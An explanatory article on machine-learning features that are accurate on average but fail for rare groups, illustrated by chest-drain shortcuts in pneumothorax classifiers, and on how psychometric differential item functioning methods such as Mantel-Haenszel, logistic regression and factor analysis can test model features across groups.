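# Finding features that are accurate on average but fail for rare groups of inputs

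## How a feature can be accurate on average and fail for a rare group

Machine-learning models make predictions from features, which are measurable properties of an input that a model uses or computes, such as a column in a table or a number inside a neural network. Some features predict the right answer on nearly all inputs but the wrong one on a small group. These errors barely lower the usual measures of accuracy, so if nobody has recorded which inputs belong to the group, the model's developers have little reason to look further.

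One well-documented case in medical imaging involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air escapes from the lung, gathers around it inside the chest and presses it inwards. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces came from patients without a drain. He then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

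The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without them. Positive predictions were right 90% of the time for patients with drains and 60% for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

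Newer models show the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies widely. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The strongest at this task, Ark+, had an overall AUC of 0.964. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, it detected 94% of those with a chest tube and 48% of those without. The 48% is uncertain because only 138 X-rays were in that last group (interval 36% to 60%), but the whole interval is far below 94%. Further training of the whole network raised the 48% only to 59%. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from images paired with text, and five of them did better on X-rays with drains.

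Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report the smallest gap in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. One reason may be that they split the healthy X-rays by drain as well, so the drain carries little information about the diagnosis within each group. Their drain labels were also unreliable. Of five X-rays they inspected by eye, three were labeled "no drain" but showed a drain. The failing group, X-rays that show a pneumothorax without a drain, makes up 973 of the 25,596 test X-rays, or 3.8%.

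### Shortcuts, constructs, groups and slices

The drain is a *shortcut feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the data without being part of what the label means. The label's meaning is the *construct*, which is what a feature is supposed to measure, here the presence of a collapsed lung. A *group* is any set of inputs (or people) that someone wants to compare with the rest, and a *group label* records which group an input belongs to. A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as "pneumothorax, no drain". The radiologist found a slice and labelled the X-rays, which turned the slice into a group that others could test.

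A classifier can get most inputs right by relying on a shortcut. In Li and colleagues' data, a chest tube appears in 1,753 of the 2,379 X-rays with pneumothorax and in 266 of the 2,379 without. A rule that predicts pneumothorax whenever a tube is present would be right on 3,866 of the 4,758 images (81%) without using any information about the lung. But it would miss all 626 patients who had a pneumothorax and no tube.

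A network can learn to rely on the tube even though the lung is visible in the image, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network reaches them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that networks tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant feature or when the relevant feature is noisier. Both conditions seem to hold here, since a plastic tube is conspicuous and the edge of a partly collapsed lung is a faint line.

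The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that careless data collection creates. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds is a product of data collection, and better sampling would remove the correlation. Drains correlate with collapsed lungs because doctors use them to treat the condition, so an accurate sample of hospital X-rays will contain that correlation, however large the sample is.

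### Why ordinary validation does not reveal the fault

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because both parts contain the same correlations.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons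 were smaller). All three give the right answer on every picture drawn in the same way, so no test on such pictures can distinguish the rules. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on similar data but fails on data that differ systematically.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut feature as one that, during training but not after deployment, carries information about the label beyond what the proper features carry. The drain fits this definition badly, because it still predicts pneumothorax after deployment in a hospital that keeps treating patients as before. The feature can fail without any change in the data, since the inputs on which it misleads are already in both the training and test sets, but are too few to matter to the average. The failure would be much worse in a clinic that screens new arrivals, where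 nearly every patient with a pneumothorax would have no drain.

### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose that a feature gives the right answer on 97% of common inputs and on 20% of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of input is:

0.995 × 0.97 + 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.966

The group lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. In general, the loss equals the group's share of the inputs multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the group and the other inputs, here 0.005 × 0.77 = 0.00385. The loss therefore can't exceed the group's share. Even if the feature had been wrong on every member of the group, overall accuracy would still have been 96.5%.

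Measured accuracy varies by chance from one random test set to the next, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation. For a test set of 2,000 inputs and a true accuracy of 97%, the standard error is the square root of 0.97 × 0.03 / 2,000, or 0.0038. The loss that the group causes is therefore about one standard error. The test set contains around ten members of the group, and the feature gets eight of them wrong. The developer sees about 68 errors instead of 60, but chance alone typically moves the count by seven or eight in either direction.

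A much larger test set would shrink the standard error, and that helps less than one might expect. Nobody hands the developer the figure of 97% to compare with. Even an endless supply of test data would yield an accuracy of 96.6%, which is equally what a feature with no weak group and a uniform error rate of 3.4% would produce. Telling the two apart takes some way of separating the group's inputs from the rest. (How many of them a test then needs is a separate calculation.)

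Sometimes an evaluation detects the failure but links it to the wrong group. Earlier studies found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that chest drains were more common in one sex than the other, and that the difference between the sexes was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain. Someone who compared only the sexes would have seen a real gap and could easily have looked for its cause in anatomy.

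A model can also do badly on a group without relying on a shortcut. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, spread evenly over seven findings. The model with the best average, MedGemma, was right 70% of the time but detected only 38% of pneumothoraces. Two others detected none out of 432, but their average accuracies of 52% and 53% were already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so MedGemma better illustrates how an average can hide a failure on one group. Kale and Bajwa could still recover the presence of a pneumothorax from the two failing models' internal activations, even though the models always answered "no". An internal feature can thus carry the right information while the model's decision is wrong, so the feature and the decision need separate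 tests.

### The same problem in a physics test

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, faced a similar problem half a century earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American education and employment, they began to ask whether standard tests were fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that history. Some of the research looked for bias in single test questions, called *items*. In 1968, for example, Cleary and Hilton examined whether score differences by race and socioeconomic level varied from item to item.

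Such studies look for cases like item 14 of the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question test of introductory mechanics. The item is about a bowling ball that falls out of an airplane. In *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2017) analysed results from 4,716 students who took the test at the end of a university course. On item 14, 67% of the men and 40% of the women answered correctly.

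That difference alone proves little, because the men also scored higher on the whole test (73% against 65%), and a group that knows more mechanics should do better on a mechanics question. So Traxler and colleagues compared men and women who had the same total score. The gap on item 14 remained, and it was large by the standard that the Educational Testing Service, a major American test publisher, applies to its own questions. Seven other items showed substantial differences, two of them in favour of women. Removing the unfair items halved the gap in total scores. It is still unclear why these questions are harder for one group, since Traxler and colleagues found no physical concept or prior experience that the items share.

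Item 14 passed the ordinary checks. Between 20% and 80% of people answered it correctly, which is the range test developers prefer, and strong students did better on it than weak ones. But women were only 23% of the sample, so every pooled figure was closer to the men's results. When Traxler and colleagues analysed all students together, many of the items that worked poorly for women went unnoticed.

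### Measurement invariance, and how it carries over to models

The property that item 14 lacks is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition, which goes back to the psychometrician William Meredith in 1993:

F(X | construct, group) = F(X | construct)

X is the response to an item, F is its probability distribution (how likely each possible response is), and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that people at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of responses, whichever group they belong to. For example, if a question is marked right or wrong, equally able people from different groups have the same chance of getting it right.

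The definition allows the groups to differ in ability. If one group has studied more, its members will answer more questions correctly even when every item is invariant. *Differential item functioning*, or DIF, is a difference between groups that remains at equal ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, treat the distinction between these two kinds of difference as fundamental. They also caution that DIF is a reason to inspect the question, not proof of unfairness.

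Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that tests and models have the same structure. A test score is usually a sum of item scores, much as a simple model's output is a weighted sum of features. An item therefore corresponds to a feature, and a person's answer corresponds to the feature's value on one input.

| Psychometrics | Machine learning | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Feature | The network's pneumothorax score |
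| Answer to the item | Value of the feature on one input | The score for one X-ray |
| Ability | True label | Pneumothorax present or absent |
| Group of people | Group of inputs | X-rays with a drain, X-rays without |

The table uses the network's score as the feature because using the drain would be circular, since the groups differ in the drain by definition. The score should depend only on the lung, but the results for Ark+ show that it does not. Among X-rays with a small pneumothorax, which have the same true label and similar severity, measurement invariance would require equal detection rates with and without a drain. The rates were 94% with a drain and 48% without one.

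The fault is hard to see in the pooled data because the right-hand side of the definition ignores group, which makes it an average over all groups, weighted by their size. Suppose that the accuracies in the arithmetic above hold for each value of the label. The pooled accuracy is then 96.6%, close to the 97% for common inputs. Nearly all of the violation is in the rare group, where accuracy is 20%. Psychometricians call the comparison group, usually the larger one, the *reference group*, and the group they suspect the fault affects the *focal group*. In the physics test, men were the reference group and women were the focal group.

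The comparison between tests and features is weakest at its starting point, because people write a test's many items to measure one construct, but nobody designed a model's features to measure anything.

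## How psychometric tests compare one item across groups

A test with many items on one subject provides its own measure of ability, the total score, because people who know more tend to score higher. Psychometricians use this score to tell differential item functioning (DIF) apart from a real difference in knowledge.

### Matching people on ability

Suppose that test-takers fall into three ability bands, and that in both groups 40% of people in the low band, 60% in the middle band and 80% in the high band answer an item correctly. This item has no differential item functioning (DIF). If the reference group is split evenly across the bands, 60% of its members answer correctly. If the focal group has 60% of its members in the low band, 30% in the middle and 10% in the high band, 50% answer correctly. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability, which psychometricians call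 *impact*.

A raw comparison can also hide DIF. Suppose the focal group's success rates in the three bands are 25%, 43% and 67%, well below the reference group's in every band. If 5% of the focal group is in the low band, 15% in the middle and 80% in the high band, 61% of the group answers correctly overall, compared with 60% of the reference group. The item looks fair in the raw figures, although it is harder for focal-group members at every level of ability.

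Nobody can observe ability directly, so most programmes match people on their total score. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), a guide to practice at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), describes these scores as imperfect for this purpose but better than the alternatives. Developers design the test to measure the relevant skill, check that its scores are consistent, and give everyone the same conditions. Using a possibly biased score to look for biased items is still somewhat circular. ETS reduces this problem by *purification*, removing items with high DIF values from the score and then matching people again.

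### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel had published in 1959 for studies of disease. The analyst counts right and wrong answers separately at each level of ability, compares the groups within each level, and then combines the comparisons. In practice each possible total score usually forms its own level. Three bands keep the arithmetic short:

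| Ability band | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 10 / 30 | 2 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 15 / 20 | 2 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 20 / 10 | 2 |

The *odds* of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low band they are 40/60, or 0.67, for the reference group and 10/30, or 0.33, for the focal group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. An item without DIF would have an odds ratio of about 1 in every band.

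To combine the bands, let A and B be the reference group's right and wrong answers in a band, C and D the focal group's, and N the number of people in the band. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

where Σ means a sum over the bands. The top line is 1,200/140 + 1,200/135 + 800/130 = 23.61 and the bottom line is 600/140 + 600/135 + 400/130 = 11.81, so α is 2. Here the answer was obvious from the table. With real data the odds ratio varies from band to band, and the formula gives more weight to bands that carry more information. (The pooled counts, 180/120 and 45/60, also happen to give an odds ratio of 2, because the two groups have broadly similar spreads of ability.)

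Could chance explain the difference? If the item worked equally well for both groups, each group's share of the right answers in a band would tend to match its share of the people. In the low band, 100 of the 140 people are in the reference group, so that group should have about 35.7 of the 50 right answers. The corresponding figures for the middle and high bands are 55.6 and 76.9, which brings the total to 168.2. The reference group actually gave 180 right answers, 11.8 more than expected.

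The variance of this count, a measure of how much it moves by chance, is the sum over bands of

(reference total × focal total × right answers × wrong answers) / (N² × (N − 1))

which comes to 6.61 + 6.45 + 4.13 = 17.18. The test statistic is then

(11.81 − 0.5)² / 17.18 = 7.44

The 0.5 corrects for counts being whole numbers. When there is no DIF, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty and 7.44 about six times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for this item's result.

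An odds ratio is hard to picture, so it helps to convert the result into a number of right answers. If the 105 members of the focal group had matched the reference group's success rate in each band, they would have given 61 right answers. They gave 45, which is 16 fewer, a difference of 15 percentage points. Psychometricians call this calculation *standardization*. According to *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992), ETS used Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it.

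### The ETS classes

ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, called the delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The example gives −2.35 × 0.693 = −1.63. Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group.

Each item then goes into one of three classes, under a rule set out by Zieky. Class A holds items whose delta is not significantly different from 0 or has an absolute value below 1. Class C holds items whose delta has an absolute value that is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Class B holds the rest.

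The example item's delta of −1.63 is too large and too clearly different from 0 for class A. Its absolute value also exceeds 1.5, but its standard error is 0.58, which gives a 95% interval from about −2.8 to −0.5. Since −1 is well inside this interval, the data don't show that the true delta is beyond 1 in absolute value, and the item is in class B. If four times as many people had answered in the same proportions, the delta would still be −1.63, but the standard error would fall to 0.29 and the item would move to class C. An item can therefore be in class B because its DIF is moderate, or because its DIF looks large but the sample is too small to confirm it.

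The rule for class C is strict. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that it often has low detection rates even in large samples. Part of the reason may be the fixed cut-off. If an item's true delta is exactly −1.5, about half of all samples will give an estimate smaller than 1.5 in size, however many people take the test. Such an item would reach class C no more than about half the time. (Small focal groups make detection harder still.)

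### Uniform and nonuniform DIF as curves

The odds ratio in the example was the same in every band, but for many items it varies. Plotting the chance of a right answer against ability for each group shows this variation. Psychometricians call the plot the *item characteristic curve*. It is usually S-shaped, low for weak test-takers and high for strong ones. An item without DIF has the same curve in both groups.

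Each of the three rows in the table below shows one such curve, read from left to right. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the reference group's average.

| Chance of a right answer at ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Focal group, uniform DIF | 6% | 16% | 33% | 58% | 79% |
| Focal group, nonuniform DIF | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |

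With uniform DIF, the focal group's curve has the same shape as the reference group's but lies 0.69 standard deviations further to the right, so a focal-group member needs that much more ability to have the same chance of success. The DIF is called uniform because the odds ratio is the same at every ability level; here it is 2, as in the worked example. The gap in percentage points still varies, from 6 at the far left to 17 in the middle, because both curves flatten out near 0% and 100%.

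The nonuniform curve is flatter and crosses the reference curve at average ability, so weak members of the focal group do better than equally weak members of the reference group, and strong members do worse. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* describes a hypothetical clinical case of the same kind, in which Asian children with few autistic traits score lower on an item than White children with the same level of traits, but Asian children with many traits score higher than their White counterparts.

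Mantel-Haenszel can miss this pattern completely. With 100 people from each group at each of the three middle abilities in the table, the reference group gives 27, 50 and 73 right answers, and the focal group gives 38, 50 and 62. The odds ratios are 0.60, 1 and 1.66, but the combined odds ratio is exactly 1 because the focal group's advantage at the lowest of these abilities cancels its disadvantage at the highest.

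The cancellation depends on the curves crossing among the people who take the test. Wallin and Huang point out that nonuniform DIF does not require this crossing. If the curves differ in slope but one group stays ahead throughout, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio still moves away from 1, but it does not show that the difference varies with ability. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF*, a simulation study of 384 conditions, found the Mantel-Haenszel procedure not very effective on items whose curves cross. Logistic regression did better on these items but produced more false alarms.

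### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms. To test an item for DIF, the analyst fits

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

P is the chance of a right answer, and group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. β₂ shifts the focal group's curve sideways (uniform DIF), and β₃ changes its slope (nonuniform DIF). If both are zero, the groups share one curve.

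The analyst fits the model without the group terms, then adds β₂, then β₃, and checks at each step whether the model fits the answers better. The usual check is a *likelihood-ratio test*. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the answers people gave. If the true values of the added terms are zero, twice the increase in the log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added term.

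In the worked example, with ability entered as three separate bands, β₂ is −0.69, which is minus the logarithm of 2. Adding β₂ to the model gives a test statistic of 8.2, close to the Mantel-Haenszel result. Letting the group difference vary between bands does not improve the fit, because the odds ratio is 2 in every band. For the item with crossing curves, β₂ is zero and β₃ is about −0.5. Adding β₃ gives a statistic of 5.5, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. Logistic regression therefore flags an item for which Mantel-Haenszel gave an odds ratio of 1 on the same 600 answers.

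Logistic regression can detect the group differences that Mantel-Haenszel misses only if the analyst includes an ability-by-group term as well as the group term. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) describes the regression method as a generalisation of the model behind Mantel-Haenszel.

### Likelihood-ratio tests in item response theory

Logistic regression treats a person's test score as an exact measurement of their ability, which *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*, by Martinková, Netík and Hladká, describes as a limitation. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates ability together with the properties of all the items. This gives more precise results but requires more computation and more test-takers.

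A common version, the two-parameter model, describes each item's curve by

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is ability. The parameter b is the item's *difficulty*, the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is its *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the curve rises there. In the table of curves above, the reference group has a = 1 and b = 0. Uniform DIF changes b to 0.69, and the nonuniform example changes a to 0.5.

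To test one item, the analyst fits the model to both groups twice. The restricted fit gives the item the same a and b in both groups, while the free fit lets them differ. Both fits allow the groups to differ in the mean and spread of ability, so a real difference in knowledge does not count as DIF. Other items, the *anchors*, keep the same parameters in both groups, which puts the groups' abilities on one scale. The item shows DIF if twice the log-likelihood is higher in the free fit by more than 5.99, the 5% cut-off for two extra parameters.

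Because the free fit lets the discrimination parameter a vary between groups, the test can find curves that cross. It can't find them with simpler models such as the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. A Rasch analysis that lets only difficulty differ between groups tests only for uniform DIF.

### Multiple-group factor analysis

Essay marks, ratings and questionnaire scales have more than two possible values. For these, researchers often use factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many items by a few underlying quantities called *factors*. For one item and one factor, the model is

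score = τ + λ × factor + error

The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose factor value is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises for each unit of the factor, and the error is whatever the factor does not explain. Multiple-group factor analysis fits this model in each group and adds equality constraints across groups in four steps.

Suppose an essay is one of several items meant to measure writing ability, and essay marks in the reference group equal 10 + 3 × ability + error. *Configural* invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same factors in both groups. It fails if, for example, the essay reflects writing ability in one group but mainly typing speed in the other.

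*Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading is 3 in the reference group and 2 in the focal group, the essay separates strong writers from weak ones less sharply in the focal group, which is nonuniform DIF. *Scalar* invariance further requires equal intercepts. If the loadings are equal but the intercept is 10 in the reference group and 8.5 in the focal group, focal-group members get 1.5 fewer marks than equally good writers in the reference group, which is uniform DIF. Researchers normally want scalar invariance before they compare two groups' average abilities, because unequal intercepts can produce different marks for groups of equal ability.

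*Strict* invariance also requires the errors to have the same variance in both groups. Suppose both groups follow the same line, so the marks are fair on average at every level of ability, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks in the reference group and 4 in the focal group. A writer one unit above average in ability has an expected mark of 13 in either group. If the pass mark is 10 and the errors follow a normal distribution, such a writer fails 7% of the time in the reference group and 23% of the time in the focal group.

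If errors are normally distributed, an item's loading, intercept and error variance determine the whole distribution of its scores at each level of the factor, so strict invariance is equivalent to Meredith's definition of measurement invariance. A right-or-wrong item needs no separate condition on its variance, because the probability of a right answer already determines the distribution.

Researchers start with the configural model, add requirements step by step, and check whether each one makes the fit noticeably worse. Each check usually covers all items together, so a failure shows that something differs between the groups but not which item is responsible. To find it, researchers relax the equality requirements one at a time. If enough items still satisfy them, the groups remain comparable under what Wallin and Huang call partial invariance. They also note that for right-or-wrong and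 graded answers, loadings correspond to discriminations in item response theory, so the two approaches are closely related.

### How large a difference matters

In a large enough sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) compared 11- and 15-year-olds on eight health complaints, using 180,553 respondents from the 2022 international Health Behaviour in School-aged Children survey. Six of the eight complaints showed significant uniform DIF, but the researchers considered only two large enough to matter: sleep difficulties and stomach ache, with absolute deltas of 1.66 and 1.45. Among adolescents with average overall scores, 83% of the older group and 70% of the younger reported trouble sleeping.

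The study, dated June 2026, was mainly meant to make the various measures of DIF size agree. It used 1,000 simulated data sets for each of 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length, ability difference and DIF. It recommends the cut-offs below. The lower number in each pair separates negligible from moderate DIF, and the higher separates moderate from large. The brackets give the smallest recommended sample, where there is one.

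| Measure of size | Earlier cut-offs | New, uniform DIF | New, nonuniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel delta | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 | – |
| Logistic-regression delta (2.35 × β₂) | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 | – |
| Gain in R² from the group terms | 0.035 and 0.07 | 0.010 and 0.021 | 0.002 and 0.008 (500) |
| SIBTEST, a weighted gap in success rates | 0.059 and 0.088 | 0.085 and 0.122 (500) | 0.066 and 0.112 (1,000) |
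| Area between the two curves | none | 0.426 and 0.638 | 0.426 and 0.638 (500) |

The cut-offs for R², a measure of how well a regression fits, change the most. The earlier cut-offs correctly classified only 27% of the simulated items with uniform DIF, mostly because they classified large DIF as negligible. The new cut-offs raise that to 63%. The Mantel-Haenszel cut-offs are unchanged because that measure clearly separates small from large DIF and hardly depends on sample size.

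Classifying items by the area between the curves is new, and it suits items whose curves cross. In the table of curves, the area is 0.69 for uniform DIF and 1.39 for nonuniform DIF, so both count as large. The nonuniform total would be zero if areas on opposite sides of the crossing point had opposite signs.

Once a difference is significant, its size determines which of these classes it falls into. The worked example, at 1.63, is therefore large under the study's cut-offs but only class B under the ETS rule. To interpret a report of "large" or "class C" DIF, a reader needs to know which convention the analyst used.

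Even with the new cut-offs, no measure classified more than about 64% of the simulated items correctly. Nonuniform DIF was also much harder to detect than uniform DIF. In simulations that included many small samples, logistic regression missed 47% of the items with nonuniform DIF, compared with 24% of those with uniform DIF. The delta values of 1 and 1.5 are still conventions. Cichrová and colleagues used them both to set the other cut-offs and to define the true classes in the simulation, so the agreement between measures doesn't show that unfairness begins at a delta of 1.5. They developed the cut-offs for right-or-wrong items, two groups and the two-parameter model, and advise caution in other settings.

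### What happens to a flagged item

At ETS, people examine flagged questions. Some flags are false alarms. If an analyst tests each of 60 items without DIF at the 5% level, about three will appear significant by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the American testing organisation ACT, notes that when a Mantel-Haenszel analysis flags close to 5% of the items, many of the flags may be false. Higher thresholds would remove some of them but would also miss items with real DIF, and the report gives this as a reason to keep reviewing flagged items by hand.

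A sound item can also show a real difference between groups. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with the same total score have about the same knowledge of algebra but may differ in geometry. If one group has studied more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF.

A statistic can show that a question is easier for one group than for equally able members of another, but it can't show whether the difference is unfair, because that depends on what the test should measure. For example, women taking a licensing test for nurses may find a question on breast cancer easier than equally able men do. The question is fair there because every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

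Zieky describes how ETS used the classes when writing and assembling tests. Question writers avoided topics that had often produced class C items, such as military subjects in tests of general skills, unless the subject required them, as American history requires questions about wars. When enough people had tried out the questions in advance, test assemblers chose from class A first and turned to class B if they ran short. They could use a class C question only if the test needed it and its DIF did not seem to come from bias. They had to record the reason for using it, and an independent reviewer had to confirm that reason.

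When a question reached a real test before enough people had answered it for a DIF analysis, ETS ran the analysis after the test but before reporting any scores. People who had not worked on the test, together with reviewers from outside ETS, reviewed every class C question, because developers might be too lenient with questions they had chosen. If the reviewers judged that a question might be unfair, ETS left it out of everyone's score.

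## Applying the item tests to a model's features and decisions

To test a model's feature for DIF, an analyst can match inputs on their true label, as a test developer matches people on ability. Suppose for now that the analyst knows the true label of every test input and can trust it. (Unreliable labels call for other matching variables.)

Matching is then easier than in a school test. ETS has to estimate ability from the same items it checks for bias. A true label comes from outside the model, so a faulty feature can't distort it. A yes-or-no label also has only two levels, so the analyst compares the groups once among the positives and once among the negatives.

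Researchers have already adapted DIF to models in at least three ways:

| Method | What the analyst tests | Matching variable |
|---|---|---|
| Differential feature functioning | The average value of one feature | A human rater's score |
| Machine-learning measurement bias | The score that a trained model gives | The score the model should predict |
| Differential algorithmic functioning | A yes-or-no decision | Attributes that justify the decision, or the true label |

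### Features in automated essay scoring

Many essay-scoring programs measure features such as grammar and organisation, then combine them to predict the score a human rater would give. *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Dorans and colleagues, 2017) applied DIF to the features of e-rater, the ETS program, grouping people by gender. A feature shows *differential feature functioning* when people with the same score have different average values of it depending on their group.

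*Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes RSMTool, a free program that runs this analysis. It sorts essays by score and plots the average of one feature at each score, with a separate line for each group. It uses averages instead of the odds of a right answer because these features can take many values. The demonstration uses real essays from a public competition, but the writers' native languages are invented because the data included no personal details. At every score, the grammar feature is lower on average for essays labeled as written by Hindi speakers, which is the pattern of uniform DIF.

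Such a gap does not necessarily mean that the feature is faulty, because a human score covers more than grammar. Suppose raters weigh grammar and argument equally. Among writers with an overall score of 4, those in one group have 4 for both, while those in another have 3 for grammar and 5 for argument. A perfect grammar feature would still differ by a point between the groups. The geometry questions in Zieky's mathematics test raise the same difficulty. Matching on the label suits features that should measure what the label means, such as a network's pneumothorax score, but can mislead when a feature should measure only part of it.

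RSMTool also checks the influence of essay length, which is close to a shortcut feature. Better writers tend to write more, but length doesn't make an essay good. The program therefore calculates how strongly each feature correlates with the human score after removing the effect of length. In the demonstration, every feature still carried some information about the score, though length accounted for a substantial part of some features' performance. This check doesn't require defining groups, but it averages over all essays, so a feature could pass it and still fail for a few unusual writers.

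Madnani and colleagues warn that the results become hard to interpret when a model has very many features. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024), Casabianca, McCaffrey and other ETS researchers have since recommended differential feature functioning as evidence of fairness only for programs with hand-made features. For programs that use a language model's internal numbers, or that ask a language model for a score, they instead recommend saliency methods, which highlight the words that most influenced the output. They recommend a test of the whole algorithm for every type of program, but they don't list any group comparison of individual features for models whose features people cannot name.

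### Machine-learning measurement bias

Psychologists increasingly use models to estimate traits, for example personality from a video interview. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, defines *machine-learning measurement bias* as differential functioning of a trained model between groups. This bias can appear as different scores for people from different groups who have the same ground-truth score, or as more accurate predictions for one group than for another. The ground-truth score is whatever the model learned to predict, such as the result of a personality questionnaire.

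They describe four ways to look for this bias. One is to compare people at the same ground-truth level, which is the closest to the Mantel-Haenszel approach but needs enough people from each group at every level. Another is to regress the model's score on the ground-truth score and check whether the groups need different lines, which doesn't require separate levels.

The analyst can also compare whole distributions, for example by checking whether groups with the same average ground-truth score get the same average score from the model. This check can miss a serious fault. Suppose two groups each have ground-truth scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model reproduces them exactly in one group but gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 in the other. Both averages are 3, although the model overrates the second group's low scorers and underrates its high scorers. Tay and colleagues therefore treat equal averages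 as insufficient evidence that a model is unbiased.

The remaining approach, comparing accuracy, can make a model look biased even when it treats the groups identically. Suppose the model detects 90% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives in both groups. It will be right on 88% of a group that is 90% positives, but on only 72% of a group that is 10% positives. The gap comes entirely from the groups' different proportions of positives. Tay and colleagues similarly warn that correlations shrink in a group whose true scores vary little.

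They also trace how bias can enter through the features. A speech recogniser may transcribe some dialects badly. If a second model computes a sentiment score from the transcript, and a third uses that score to estimate personality, the error passes down the chain. To test a feature in the middle of such a chain, they suggest having people code the behaviour itself, such as smiling, and comparing the computed feature with the coded behaviour in each group. This also deals with the problem of the grammar feature, because a smile detector is then tested on people matched by how much they smile, not by their personality.

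Tay and colleagues also count a model as biased if it uses different features or weights for different groups, even if its scores are equally accurate for all of them, because it measures people by different standards. They acknowledge that treating groups separately may be a way to get equal results from biased data. But a developer who repairs a feature for one rare group could remove the difference in errors and still have a model that is biased by this definition.

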